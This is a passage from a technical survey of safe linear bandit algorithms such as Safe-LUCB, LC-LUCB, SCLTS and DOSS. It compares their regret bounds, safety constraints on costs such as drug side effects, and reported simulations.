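Setting the derivative to zero gives T′ = (KT/4)^(2/3), the length Amani and colleagues use. Both terms are then of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, a run of T = 1,000,000 rounds needs about 10,000 rounds of random exploration. After that, the safety constraint adds regret of around 1/√10,000 = 0.01 per round, or another 10,000 in total. An ordinary bandit's regret, which is of order √T, would be about 1,000. The constants can matter too. K contains both 1/τ and 1/√λ₋, so halving the limit makes phase one about 2.5 times as long.

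This bound also holds when Δ is positive but the learner doesn't know it. The better √T bound requires the learner to know Δ, or a positive lower bound on it, to choose T′.

### Why the best action usually lies on the limit

When the action set is convex and the reward is linear, Δ = 0 whenever the limit changes which action is best. Suppose instead that Δ > 0, so the cost of x* is below τ, and that some unsafe action y has a higher reward. Moving from x* towards y would raise the reward, and a short enough move would keep the cost under τ, so x* would not be the best safe action. A positive Δ therefore means that x* would still be the best action without the limit.

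The √T result for convex action sets therefore covers only problems in which the limit doesn't affect the best achievable reward. Even then, the limit restricts which actions the learner can try at first, because it starts without enough data to show that x* is safe. If the most effective treatment would break the limit, as in the drug examples that motivate this field, Δ is zero and the guarantee is T^(2/3).

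Finite action sets are different because the learner usually can't play anything between two actions. Δ would be zero only if an arm's constraint value were exactly τ, which would be a coincidence. Amani and colleagues extend Safe-LUCB to this setting, including versions where the available arms change each round. They require at least one arm inside the starting set in each round of phase one, and a positive gap in every round.

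All their simulations have a positive gap. One compares Safe-LUCB with a version that skips phase one, on a two-dimensional problem where actions are points in the square [−1, 1]². The horizon is 100,000 rounds, the noise scale is 0.1 and phase one lasts 1,054 rounds. With phase one, the certified set already contained the best action when phase two began. Without it, the set still did not contain the best action after 50,000 rounds, and regret per round was much higher. The eigenvalue argument predicts this result if the optimistic actions keep pointing in similar directions, because the learner then collects almost no data in the others.

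The best action in that problem is a corner of the square, and it would still be the best without the limit. With the parameters that Amani and colleagues give, its expected cost is about −2.3 and the limit is 0.9, so Δ is roughly 3.2. The simulation shows that a learner without random exploration can get stuck even when the best action is very far from the limit. But it covers only one problem, chosen to illustrate the point, and does not test the harder case of Δ = 0.

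Amani and colleagues also propose GSLUCB, a variant for when Δ is unknown. GSLUCB initially sets phase one to the full T^(2/3) length. During this phase, it repeatedly computes a lower confidence bound on Δ, which is the smallest gap implied by any parameter in the confidence set. Once the bound is positive, it recalculates how many exploratory rounds a gap of that size would need, and stops exploring as soon as it has completed that many.

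Amani and colleagues tested GSLUCB on 15 arms in four dimensions, five from the starting set and ten from the unit ball, and averaged the results over 20 random problems. GSLUCB had much lower regret than Safe-LUCB run as if Δ were zero, and came close to Safe-LUCB given the true Δ. They give no separate regret proof for GSLUCB and only observe that it should match the T^(2/3) bound in the worst case. The lower bound on Δ is also difficult to compute in general, and they give a practical method only for finite sets of arms. When Δ is zero, a valid lower bound never becomes positive, so GSLUCB explores for the full length and gains nothing.

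They leave open whether any algorithm can do better than T^(2/3) when Δ = 0, and they prove no lower bound for that case. I suspect the analysis overstates the loss, because it ignores what the learner finds out in phase two about which actions are safe. A learner that observes its costs directly can reach √T without a separate exploration phase, as the next section explains, but that result alone does not settle the case where costs are never observed.

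### When the limit is a floor on reward

The gap is always positive when the learner knows a baseline action x₀ with expected reward r₀ and every action must have an expected reward of at least (1 − α)r₀, where α is a fraction chosen by the designer. This rule is stricter than the one in the conservative bandits of Wu and colleagues, which applies such a floor only to the cumulative reward. It is a hard constraint on every action in the sense used so far, with −θᵀx as the cost and −(1 − α)r₀ as the limit.

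The best action earns at least r₀, so it exceeds the floor by at least αr₀ and the constraint never rules it out. Both facts are known before learning starts, which removes the two obstacles to √T regret in Safe-LUCB, an unknown gap and a gap of zero.

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) is motivated by clinical trials, where the baseline is the best combination of treatments known so far and no patient should receive one that is expected to do much worse. The paper sets the floor at a fixed number b, which is less than r₀, and calls the difference r₀ − b an exploration budget because it is the most the learner may give up in any round. Unlike the budgets in the previous section, this budget doesn't carry over to later rounds.

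Their algorithm, SEGE (Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation), explores by playing a mixture (1 − ρ)x₀ + ρu, where u is a random point on the edge of the action set. If the action set is a ball of radius 1, u is at most 2 away from x₀, so moving a fraction ρ of the way changes the expected reward by at most 2Sρ. The mixture is therefore safe whenever

ρ ≤ (r₀ − b)/(2S).

As data accumulate, SEGE finds the action whose reward has the highest lower confidence bound. If that bound is at least r₀, the action replaces x₀ in the mixture, and SEGE then explores around an action that may be better than the baseline.

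The greedy action is the one that would be best if the current estimate of θ were exactly right. SEGE plays it only if the bottom of its confidence interval is at least b and λmin(Vₜ) is at least c√t, for a constant c that the designer picks. Otherwise SEGE explores. The second condition balances the regret from exploring against the regret from errors in the estimate. Khezeli and Bitar assume that the action set is an ellipsoid, so the best action changes smoothly with θ, and a small error in the estimate reduces reward only in proportion to the error's square. With an eigenvalue of c√t, the squared error is about log t/√t, which adds up to about √T·log T over T rounds. Keeping the eigenvalue that high takes about √T rounds of exploration, so total expected regret is of order √T·log T.

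The safety guarantee applies to each round separately, with a risk level δₜ that may vary. A designer who wants a hard constraint over the whole run has to choose levels that add up to at most δ. Khezeli and Bitar do this in their simulation by setting δₜ = 6δ/(π²t²), with δ = 0.1.

In that simulation, the actions form a disc of radius 1, the baseline has a reward of 2.24 and the floor is 80% of that, about 1.79. The best action earns 2.4, so the baseline is fairly good. SEGE stayed above the floor in all 250 runs. CLUCB, an algorithm that enforces only a cumulative floor, fell below 1.79 early on. CLUCB also had lower regret at first, because SEGE had to explore in small steps around the baseline.

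### How often the learner has to fall back on the baseline

SEGE never finishes exploring, because it requires the eigenvalue to keep growing like √t. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) shows that certifying the best action requires an eigenvalue of only about log t. After that, the ordinary exploration of a linear bandit algorithm is enough.

They give two algorithms. SCLUCB chooses optimistically, like phase two of Safe-LUCB. SCLTS uses Thompson sampling, a method that draws a random parameter from around the current estimate and plays the certified action that would be best if that parameter were true. This avoids the hard maximisation in optimistic methods. In both algorithms, the learner plays its preferred action only if the certified set is not empty and

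λmin(Vₜ) ≥ (2Lβₜ/(κ + αr₀))²,

where κ is a known lower bound on how much better the best action is than the baseline. (The learner can use κ = 0 if it knows nothing better.) Since κ + αr₀ is a lower bound on the best action's safety margin, this is the Safe-LUCB condition again, with a gap that the learner can work out in advance. The difference is that the learner checks the condition in every round instead of fixing the length of phase one beforehand.

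When the data fail this test, the learner plays (1 − ρ)x₀ + ρζ, where ζ is a random vector of length 1. The perturbation should be as large as safety allows, because larger steps teach more. In the worst case ζ points directly against a θ of length S, and the expected reward is (1 − ρ)r₀ − ρS. For this to be at least (1 − α)r₀, the learner needs ρ(r₀ + S) ≤ αr₀, or

ρ ≤ αr₀/(S + r₀).

In one example, r₀ = 0.5, S = 1 and α = 0.2, so the floor is 0.4 and the largest safe ρ is 1/15. The worst possible expected reward is (14/15)·0.5 − 1/15, which is exactly 0.4. SEGE's formula would allow only 1/20, because it assumes the largest possible difference in reward between two actions, without using r₀ to tighten that bound. If the baseline changes from round to round, Moradipari and colleagues put the smallest baseline reward in the numerator and the largest in the denominator, so that ρ is safe for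 every baseline.

Their bound on the number of these cautious rounds follows from two facts. Whenever the learner plays a perturbed baseline, the smallest eigenvalue must be below the threshold, which grows like log t. (This is also true if the learner did so because the certified set was empty, since a larger eigenvalue would have put the best action in it.) But each perturbed baseline adds about ρ²σ² to the smallest eigenvalue, where σ² is the variance of ζ in its least variable direction, equal to 1/d if ζ is uniform on the sphere. After about

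(2Lβ_T/(κ + αr₀))²/(ρ²σ²)

such rounds, the eigenvalue has passed the threshold. This number grows like log T, compared with √T for SEGE. Total regret is of order √T·log T for SCLUCB and √T·log^(3/2) T for SCLTS, and the action set can be any bounded, closed convex set that contains the unit ball.

The number of cautious rounds can be large even though it grows only logarithmically. Both ρ and αr₀ are proportional to α, so if κ = 0, halving α multiplies the number of cautious rounds by about 16. The constants are also large in the example above, where Moradipari and colleagues set λ = 1 and d = 2 and the actions form the unit disc. The best possible reward is about 0.64, so κ + αr₀ is at most 0.24, and βₜ is at least √λ·S = 1. The threshold is therefore at least 69. Each play of the perturbed baseline adds about 0.002 to the smallest eigenvalue, so the published rule should need more than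 30,000 rounds to reach the threshold. In their plot, however, SCLTS starts to earn more than the perturbed baseline within the first 3,000 rounds. The simulation presumably used a less strict test, so its curves are weak evidence of how the rule behaves with the constants from the proof.

This also affects how much weight to give the comparison with SEGE, which Moradipari and colleagues ran with α = 0.2 on 100 random problems, again with the unit disc as the action set. SEGE's regret grew faster at the start and varied widely between problems, while SCLTS and SCLUCB had lower regret that varied much less. Moradipari and colleagues attribute the difference to SEGE's heavier reliance on the baseline. This fits the theory, but they report the results only as curves. In a separate test over 10,000 rounds, regret was lower for larger values of α, as expected when the learner can take larger steps.

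### What happens when reward and safety come apart

A floor on reward protects patients from a treatment that doesn't work, but it does not limit side effects. Moradipari and colleagues therefore extend SCLTS to a constraint that has its own unknown vector and its own noisy measurements. Every action must score at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's score on this second measure, and the number of cautious rounds still grows like log T.

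However, the extension relies on the strong assumption that the action with the highest reward also scores at least as well as the baseline on the safety measure. This again guarantees a positive gap, but it rules out cases such as a drug that works better than the current one and has worse side effects. The result is useful where reward and safety tend to go together, or where the baseline is poor on both, but it doesn't cover the trade-offs between the two that make a separate cost limit necessary.

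They also adapt SCLUCB to the model of Amani and colleagues, in which the cost is θᵀBx and the learner never observes it. The known safe action is the origin, so the cautious action is a random vector of length τ/(‖B‖S). The learner plays such vectors until the smallest eigenvalue reaches (2Lβₜ‖B‖/Δ)². For Δ > 0 this gives √T·log T regret, the same order as Safe-LUCB, but the learner still needs to know Δ to run the test. They do not discuss Δ = 0, so this adaptation does not improve the T^(2/3) bound.

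### Several learners under one floor

*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) applies the same method to a network of N learners. Each has its own reward vector, but all of them play the same action in each round, and both the reward and the floor depend on the average of the N vectors. The learners can communicate only with their neighbours, so after each new action they spend several rounds exchanging and averaging their observations until each has a good estimate of the network's average reward. They repeat the same action during these rounds, so a poor action loses more reward than it would with a single learner.

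The algorithm perturbs the baseline and tests eigenvalues in the same way as SCLUCB. Averaging reduces the noise, and Afsharrad and colleagues summarise their regret bound as roughly d√T/√N, times a communication factor that grows logarithmically with N and T and is larger for poorly connected networks. They conclude that safety adds little regret, since the cautious rounds contribute only a logarithmic term.

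The 1/√N improvement applies only to part of the bound. The confidence radius also contains two terms that do not shrink as the network grows: √λ·S, which accounts for the bias of the estimate, and L/√λ, which accounts for errors in averaging. In the reported experiments (R = 0.01, λ = 0.1, S = L = 1), these terms add up to about 3.5, while the noise term is below 0.1 even for a single learner. Adding learners therefore hardly changes the radius or the number of cautious rounds.

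The estimates do improve with more learners, but by less and less. After 1,000 rounds on fully connected networks, the error in the estimated average vector was 0.00326 for one learner and 0.00106 for ten, close to the factor of √10 that the theory suggests. With 100 learners it was 0.000554, and with 1,000 it was 0.000517, so the last tenfold increase reduced the error by only about 7%. The simulated networks of 100 learners stayed above the reward floor whether each learner had 4 neighbours or 99, and the better-connected networks had lower regret.

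## Starting from one known safe action

Safe-LUCB's regret grows like T^(2/3) when the best safe action lies exactly on the limit. LC-LUCB (Linear Constraint Linear UCB), by Pacchiano and colleagues, keeps regret to roughly √T even then, without a separate exploration phase. Its learner observes a noisy cost after every action, which Safe-LUCB's learner never does. The learner also knows one safe action x₀, with its reward r₀ and cost c₀.

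The available actions may change from round to round, for instance because each new patient can tolerate different treatments. But each round's set must contain x₀ and be star-convex around it. All expected rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1.

### Cautious about cost, optimistic about reward

Knowing c₀ also gives the cost of every multiple of x₀. LC-LUCB splits each action into a multiple of x₀ and a remainder perpendicular to it, and estimates only the remainder's cost. Adding the known cost of the multiple to the top of the confidence interval for the remainder's cost gives an upper bound Uₜ(x) on the cost of x. The certified set contains every available action with Uₜ(x) ≤ τ. The remainder for x₀ is zero, so Uₜ(x₀) equals c₀ and the certified set is never empty.

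From this set the learner picks the action with the highest optimistic reward,

θ̂ₜᵀx + α_r·βₜ·√(xᵀVₜ⁻¹x).

An ordinary optimistic algorithm has α_r = 1. LC-LUCB uses a larger value, which widens the confidence set for the reward. A second factor, α_c ≥ 1, can widen the confidence set for the cost in the same way, but Pacchiano and colleagues leave it at 1 in their main result.

In the earlier dose example, x₀ is a dose of zero and a higher dose always looks more beneficial, so the learner gives the largest dose it can certify as safe. That dose rises from 0.3 towards 0.6 as data accumulate. A learner that stays at 0.3 needs about 240 rounds to estimate μ to within 0.1. One that raises the dose whenever it can needs a little over 100, provided its estimate of μ stays close to the true value of 0.5.

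Finding the best certified action can be computationally hard, even when the action set is convex. The problem is easy when the set consists of finitely many line segments that start at x₀, as with the three drugs that doctors may not combine. The learner searches each segment for the last certified point. The optimistic reward is convex, so its maximum over the certified part of a segment is at one of the two ends. The learner therefore only has to compare x₀ with the last certified dose of each drug.

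### Why the reward confidence set has to be wider

With α_r = 1, the usual regret proof fails because the best safe action x* may not be certified yet. Suppose the learner in the dose example has estimated μ as 0.5 ± 0.1, so the largest certified dose is 0.5. It estimates the benefit per unit of dose from the same doses, so if the noise is similar, that estimate might be 1 ± 0.1. The optimistic reward of the certified dose is then 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55, which is lower than the best safe dose's true reward of 0.6.

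Widening the reward interval corrects this. With α_r = 2, the optimistic reward becomes 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, which matches the reward of the best safe dose. The aim of the proof is to find one value of α_r that is large enough in every round, whatever the data.

Suppose x* is not certified. Starting at x₀, move in a straight line towards x* until certification stops. If γ is the fraction of the way covered, the action reached is (1 − γ)x₀ + γx*. Star-convexity guarantees that this action is available. Its upper cost bound is (1 − γ)c₀ + γUₜ(x*), because the learner knows the cost of x₀ exactly. At the point where certification stops, this bound equals τ, so

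γ = (τ − c₀)/(Uₜ(x*) − c₀).

Let w be the half-width of the cost interval for x* before any widening. The true cost of x* is at most τ, the estimate can exceed the true cost by at most w, and the upper bound adds another α_c·w. So Uₜ(x*) is at most τ + (1 + α_c)w, and therefore

(1 − γ)/γ ≤ (1 + α_c)w/(τ − c₀).

Stopping early loses reward. If r* is the reward of x*, the action reached earns less than x* by (1 − γ)(r* − r₀). But the learner is also uncertain about the reward of this action, by at least γw, since the same actions produce the data on rewards and on costs. The reward estimate may be too low by one half-width, and the optimistic reward adds α_r half-widths, so the optimistic value exceeds the true reward by at least γ(α_r − 1)w. Optimism holds if this excess covers the loss:

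γ(α_r − 1)w ≥ (1 − γ)(r* − r₀).

After dividing by γ and inserting the bound on (1 − γ)/γ, w appears on both sides and cancels. The learner doesn't know r*, but r* is at most 1. The condition is therefore

(1 + α_c)(1 − r₀) ≤ (τ − c₀)(α_r − 1).

Because w cancels, the same α_r works in every round. When the cost of x* is very uncertain, the learner has to stop far short of x*, but the reward of x* is then uncertain too, so the widened interval compensates in proportion.

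The dose example shows how tight the argument is. Suppose both estimates are as unfavourable as the error bars allow, with μ at 0.6 ± 0.1 and the benefit at 0.9 ± 0.1. The largest certified dose is then 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and its optimistic reward reaches 0.6 only if α_r is at least 5. The condition gives exactly the same value when r* = 0.6, r₀ = 0, τ − c₀ = 0.3 and α_c = 1. LC-LUCB would use about 7.7 because it must allow for r* up to 1.

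The proof doesn't depend on how far the cost of x* is below τ, so it still holds when that cost is exactly τ. But it requires any action with an uncertain cost to also have an uncertain reward. This can fail in Safe-LUCB's model, where the cost of x is θᵀBx, because playing x may teach the learner little about θ in the direction Bx. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore claim the √T rate for that model only in special cases, such as convex action sets with B equal to the identity matrix.

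### The price of a poor safe action

With α_c = 1, the smallest α_r that meets the condition is

α_r = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀).

Suppose the cost limit is τ = 0.3 and the known safe action earns r₀ = 0.5. If its cost is 0.1, the safety margin is 0.2 and α_r must be at least 6. If its cost is 0.25, the margin is 0.05 and α_r must be at least 21. A small margin raises α_r less when the safe action has a high reward. With a cost of 0.25 and a reward of 0.9, α_r = 5 is enough.

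Once optimism holds, the reward lost in a round is at most of the order of the widened reward interval, so the regret bound is proportional to α_r. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret is at most

α_r·β_T·√(2dT·log(1 + TL²/λ)).

Up to logarithms, this bound is of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀))·d√T. It is 3.5 times as large for the safe action with cost 0.25 as for the one with cost 0.1. The theorem, the lower bound and the simulations all indicate that learning is harder when the ratio (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀) is larger, although one sentence in the paper has this backwards.

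The factor α_r depends only on x₀ and stays fixed for the whole run. Once the learner has certified x*, it no longer needs the wider interval, but it cannot detect when this happens, so it keeps exploring as widely as before. With α_r = 21, it can keep trying actions long after an ordinary bandit algorithm would have rejected them.

The method extends to several limits at once. The learner keeps a separate cost estimate for each limit and certifies an action only if it meets every limit. The smallest safety margin then replaces τ − c₀ in the formula for α_r and in the regret bound.

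### A lower bound from two similar problems

No algorithm can avoid the safety margin altogether. Pacchiano and colleagues show that, if the run is long enough, every algorithm has regret of at least

max( d√T/(8e²), (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²) )

on some problem. The first term is the known lower bound for linear bandits without a safety limit. The second comes from a pair of problems that are hard to tell apart.

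In these problems an action is a lottery over unrelated arms, and the limit applies to the lottery's expected cost. The set of all lotteries is convex, so LC-LUCB's assumptions hold. With τ = 0.3, r₀ = 0.5 and c₀ = 0.25, the arms that matter are these:

| Arm | Expected reward | Cost in problem A | Cost in problem B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known safe arm | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| High-reward arm | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
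| Uncertain arm | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

In problem A, the best lottery picks the known safe arm with probability 2/3 and the high-reward arm with probability 1/3. It has an expected cost of exactly 0.3 and earns 0.67. In problem B the uncertain arm is as cheap as the known safe arm and should take its place, which raises the reward to 0.81. (Pacchiano and colleagues give the uncertain arm alone as the best choice in problem B. Mixing in the high-reward arm earns more, but the proof still works.)

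A learner with low regret must therefore use the known safe arm often in problem A and rarely in problem B. It can tell which problem it faces only from the costs it observes when it pulls the uncertain arm. The expected cost of that arm differs between the problems by 3(τ − c₀), here 0.15, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so telling the problems apart takes on the order of 1/(τ − c₀)² pulls. In problem A, each of those pulls uses slack that the high-reward arm could have used, at a loss of 4(1 − r₀)/7, or about 0.29. Multiplying the number of pulls by the loss per pull gives the order of the second term.

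This term matters only when the margin τ − c₀ is very small. For d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and r₀ = 0.5, it exceeds the first term only if the margin is below about 0.012. If the margin is of order 1/√T, learning is impossible in the worst case because regret must grow in proportion to T.

The upper and lower bounds leave a large gap. The upper bound multiplies d√T by a factor that grows as the margin shrinks, while the margin term in the lower bound does not grow with T. For a fixed margin and a long enough run, the lower bound is that of an ordinary linear bandit. It therefore doesn't show that LC-LUCB's factor of 6 or 21 is unavoidable in long runs. Pacchiano and colleagues also leave open whether the square in (τ − c₀)² is optimal.

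### When the reward and cost of the safe action are unknown

A company may know that its current strategy is safe without knowing exactly how safe. In that case it can't calculate α_r, which depends on r₀ and c₀. Pacchiano and colleagues add a warm start, in which the learner plays only x₀ and averages the rewards and costs it observes.

After t plays, each average is within e = √(2·log(2T/δ)/t) of its true value, with high probability. The learner stops when the average cost plus 3e is at most τ and the average reward plus 3e is at most 1. By then, its estimates of the margins τ − c₀ and 1 − r₀ are each between 0.5 and 1.5 times the true value. This accuracy is enough because a constant-factor error in α_r changes the regret bound only by a constant factor.

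The warm start takes at most

32·log(2T/δ)·max(1/(τ − c₀)², 1/(1 − r₀)²)

rounds, and each of them loses at most 1 − r₀ of reward. For T = 1,000,000, δ = 0.05 and r₀ = 0.5, this is up to about 14,000 rounds when the safety margin is 0.2, and up to about 224,000 when it is 0.05. In the second case the learner may spend more than a fifth of the run on x₀ just to find out how much room it has.

A very good safe action can also prolong the warm start, which makes little sense in practice. If r₀ = 0.99, the second term in the maximum allows more than 5 million rounds, but the whole run is only 1,000,000 rounds. Playing x₀ throughout would lose at most 10,000 in total, so estimating 1 − r₀ precisely has little value here.

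After the warm start, the learner no longer has an exact value for c₀, so it estimates the cost of actions in every direction, including that of x₀. Pacchiano and colleagues set α_r/α_c equal to the estimated ratio of 1 − r₀ to τ − c₀. Used as written, this rule can make α_r too small for the condition above. The estimated ratio may be as low as a third of the true one, so tripling it in the formula for α_r is safe. The regret bound then has the same order but a larger constant.

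### Thompson sampling as an alternative

Moradipari and colleagues had earlier proposed Safe-LTS for the same hard constraint on every action. Like their SCLTS, it applies Thompson sampling within the certified set. According to Pacchiano and colleagues, its regret bound is of order d^(3/2)√T/τ. Safe-LTS assumes a fixed convex action set in which the origin is the known safe action, so c₀ = 0 and the safety margin is τ.

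LC-LUCB's bound is better by a factor of √d, and it covers changing action sets and safe actions other than the origin. It also shows that a high r₀ makes the problem easier. However, regret bounds do not measure computation. Gangrade and Saligrama classify the exact optimisation in methods like LC-LUCB as NP-hard for general convex sets, so no efficient algorithm is known. The usual relaxation replaces it with 2d easier problems per round and raises the regret to d^(3/2)√T, the same order as Safe-LTS, which solves only one such problem. In practice, LC-LUCB therefore keeps its √d advantage mainly when the action set consists of a manageable number of line segments.

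Gangrade and Saligrama reduce the computation further with S-COLTS, which randomly perturbs the estimates of both reward and cost. Each round then requires solving an optimisation problem with only linear constraints, apart from any that define the action set. The solution may be unsafe, so the learner scales it back towards x₀ until it is certified safe. Regret is again of order d^(3/2)√T, multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward and safety margin of x₀.

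Pacchiano and colleagues compared LC-LUCB with Safe-LTS in two simulations, both with x₀ = 0. In the first, the actions are line segments from the origin to ten points in ten dimensions, and the limit is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. LC-LUCB met the constraint and had lower regret than Safe-LTS at all three limits. The ranking was the same in three and five dimensions. Learning was slower at lower limits, as the theory predicts.

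The limit does not always exclude the best action in this test. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that at τ = 0.8 the action that would be best without a limit is already safe. The vectors they list give that action a cost of about 0.42 in ten dimensions. If that is right, a limit of 0.5 doesn't exclude it either, and only the runs with τ = 0.2 show how the algorithms behave when safety reduces the best achievable reward.

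The second simulation uses the unit ball in five and ten dimensions, with random reward vectors, cost vectors and limits. To make LC-LUCB's optimisation tractable, Pacchiano and colleagues approximate the ball with line segments from the origin to random points on its surface. LC-LUCB again had lower regret. Each curve averages only ten runs, so the results support the ranking of the two algorithms on these problems but are weak evidence of how large the difference is elsewhere.

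### Limiting the average cost of a lottery

LC-LUCB doesn't work for unrelated arms, but Pacchiano and colleagues also give algorithms for the weaker constraint introduced earlier, which limits only the expected cost under a probability distribution over actions.

OPLB (Optimistic-Pessimistic Linear Bandit) applies LC-LUCB's method to this problem. The expected reward and cost of a lottery depend only on its average action, so the learner can treat that average as the action. A lottery can always put some probability on x₀, so the original action set does not have to be star-convex. The proof and the condition on α_r carry over. The regret bound has the same order, with an extra term because the learner's observations come from the action it draws, not from the average. But the optimisation can be intractable even for the line-segment sets that LC-LUCB handles easily.

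The computation becomes simple again when there are K separate arms. OPB (Optimistic Pessimistic Bandit) calculates an upper confidence bound for the reward and the cost of each arm, with the reward interval widened by α_r. It then chooses the probabilities that maximise the optimistic reward while keeping the upper bound on the average cost at or below τ. This is a linear program, and it always has a solution that uses at most two arms. The learner can simply check every arm and every pair of arms. Regret is of order

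(1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀))·√(KT),

up to logarithms. Treating the arms as a K-dimensional linear bandit would give K√T in place of √(KT).

One simulation of OPB has four arms with expected rewards 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and expected costs 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The first arm is known to be safe. When the cost limit τ is 0.2, the fourth arm is the best choice, but its cost is exactly at the limit, so the upper confidence bound on that cost is always above the limit. OPB can still use this arm often by choosing at random between it and the first arm. If the upper bound on the fourth arm's cost is 0.25, for instance, picking it with probability 0.8 and the first arm otherwise gives an upper bound of 0.2 on the average cost. The probability of picking the fourth arm rises towards 1 as the cost estimate improves. In the simulation, the average cost stayed within the limit and the reward approached the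 optimum.

Pacchiano and colleagues also ran OPB on random problems with 5, 10 and 20 arms, in which the safe arm had no reward and no cost. Regret was higher for τ = 0.2 than for 0.5 or 0.8. Some methods for multi-step problems also require policies to be safe only on average over an episode.

### Limiting the cost that actually occurs

A dose with an expected cost of exactly τ satisfies LC-LUCB's constraint, but if the noise is symmetric, about half of the patients who receive it will have side effects above the limit. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) instead applies the limit to the realised cost, which includes the noise.

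In their model, a patient arrives in each round with a vector z of d features, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. The learner chooses a dose x between 0 and 1. The observed reward and cost are

g(x)·(θᵀz + reward noise) and g(x)·(μᵀz + cost noise),

where g is a known increasing function with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. A higher dose therefore makes the outcome more variable as well as stronger. If R bounds the scale of the cost noise, the realised cost is at most τ with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

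g(x)·(μᵀz + R·√(2·log(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

The algorithm, High-Probability Constrained UCB, replaces μᵀz with the top of its confidence interval to find the largest dose it can certify as safe for that patient. It gives this dose if its optimistic estimate of the benefit is positive, and otherwise gives none. A dose of zero has zero cost by definition, so the model already contains a known safe action, although Dragazis and Pacchiano present the lack of one as an advantage over earlier work. Known bounds on μ and z also allow a small positive dose in the first round.

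The extra term in the condition can reduce the dose considerably. In the earlier dose example, with μᵀz = 0.5, τ = 0.3, R = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and g(x) = x, a limit on the expected cost allows a dose of 0.6, while a limit on the realised cost allows only about 0.40. The condition can be stricter than necessary because it has to hold for any noise distribution with this bound on its scale. If the noise were known to be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, a dose of 0.45 would still keep 95% of patients within the limit.

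A δ of 0.05 applies to each round separately, so among 1,000 patients up to 50 could be expected to exceed the limit. To keep the probability of even one violation below 5% over the whole run, a designer can divide δ by the number of rounds. The largest dose in the example then falls to about 0.32. (The algorithm also needs a second error probability, for the confidence sets.)

Dragazis and Pacchiano prove a regret bound of order (1 + SL/τ)·d√T, up to logarithmic factors, where S bounds the lengths of θ and μ, and L bounds the length of z. The bound doesn't depend on δ, because the benchmark is the best dose under the same condition on the realised cost. A stricter δ lowers the benchmark along with the learner's reward, so the fall in the dose from 0.6 to 0.40 in the example doesn't count as regret.

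Learning is also unusually easy in this model because the noise shrinks with the dose. After a positive dose, the learner can divide the observed cost by g(x) to get μᵀz plus noise of the same size whatever the dose was, so a tiny dose is as informative as a full one. In LC-LUCB's model the noise doesn't shrink with the dose, so the learner learns less from small doses. Real measurements usually contain some error even at very small doses, which would make those doses less informative here too.

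In Dragazis and Pacchiano's experiments, High-Probability Constrained UCB exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds for every τ from 0.1 to 1. A baseline that limits only the expected cost exceeded it in 23.9% of rounds at τ = 0.1 and in 13.2% at τ = 1. The baseline was not designed to limit the realised cost, and they acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely appropriate. In their synthetic problems the features point in random directions, so about half of the patients don't benefit from treatment, and a learner that knows this gives them no dose. For the others, symmetric noise pushes the cost above the limit at most half of the time. The baseline's rate should therefore be at most about 25%, and the result for τ = 0.1 is close to that.

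Dragazis and Pacchiano also tested the algorithm on NASA data about ageing lithium-ion batteries, with the current as the dose, the change in voltage as the reward and the temperature as the cost. A language model turned each battery's recent history into 2,048 features. They fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated its parameters as the truth when calculating regret. The test shows that the algorithm can run with thousands of features, but not how safe it would be if the linear model were wrong. They leave a thorough study with clinical data to future work.

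## When no safe action is known in advance

LC-LUCB and the other zero-violation methods start from a known safe action. Sometimes none is known, as when even the lowest available dose of a new drug might exceed the limit. An algorithm can then guarantee only that total violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so the average violation per round shrinks towards zero.

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, defend this weaker promise on practical grounds. A limit on side effects is usually a point on a continuous scale, so a patient slightly above it is hardly worse off than one slightly below. The limit also applies to expected side effects, so even a permitted dose will harm some patients. These reasons support tolerating small excesses, but not the occasional large ones that Chen and colleagues also accept. Total violation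 can be the same whether one patient is far above the limit or many are barely above it.

### Optimism about safety as well as reward

*Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024) presents an algorithm, called DOSS in the final version, that chooses from the possible set instead of the certified set. It picks the action in the possible set with the highest optimistic reward. The paper describes this as doubly optimistic play.

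In the dose example, with μ estimated as 0.5 ± 0.1, DOSS gives a dose of 0.75, which exceeds the best safe dose of 0.6. But a measurement there gives 2.25 times as much information about μ as one at 0.5, the largest certified dose. As the error bar narrows, the largest dose that could be safe falls towards 0.6.

At the start every dose up to 1 is possible, so DOSS begins with a dose of 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.2. With the same noise as before, and an estimate that stays close to 0.5, DOSS reaches an error bar of 0.1 after about 26 rounds, while a learner that always gives the largest certified dose needs a little over 100. But those 26 DOSS doses all exceed the limit, by a total of about 3.2. After 10,000 rounds the total violation is a little under 100, or about 0.01 per round.

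For any action in the possible set, the excess in one round is at most the full width of its cost interval:

μᵀxₜ − τ ≤ 2βₜ·√(xₜᵀVₜ⁻¹xₜ).

These widths add up to about d√T, by the same argument that bounds the estimation errors of an ordinary linear bandit. The regret bound is also of order d√T. Because x* is among the candidates, DOSS does not need LC-LUCB's wider reward intervals. Neither bound gets worse when the safety margin is small, and DOSS assumes only that some safe action exists.

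Regret is defined slightly differently here, as the sum of max(θᵀx* − θᵀxₜ, 0), so an unsafe action with a higher reward than x* counts as zero instead of reducing the total. Otherwise, extra reward from unsafe rounds could cancel losses in other rounds. In the dose example, DOSS never gives less than 0.6 while its confidence set is correct, so its regret is zero and its only errors while learning are constraint violations.

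### Smaller regret when the action set has corners

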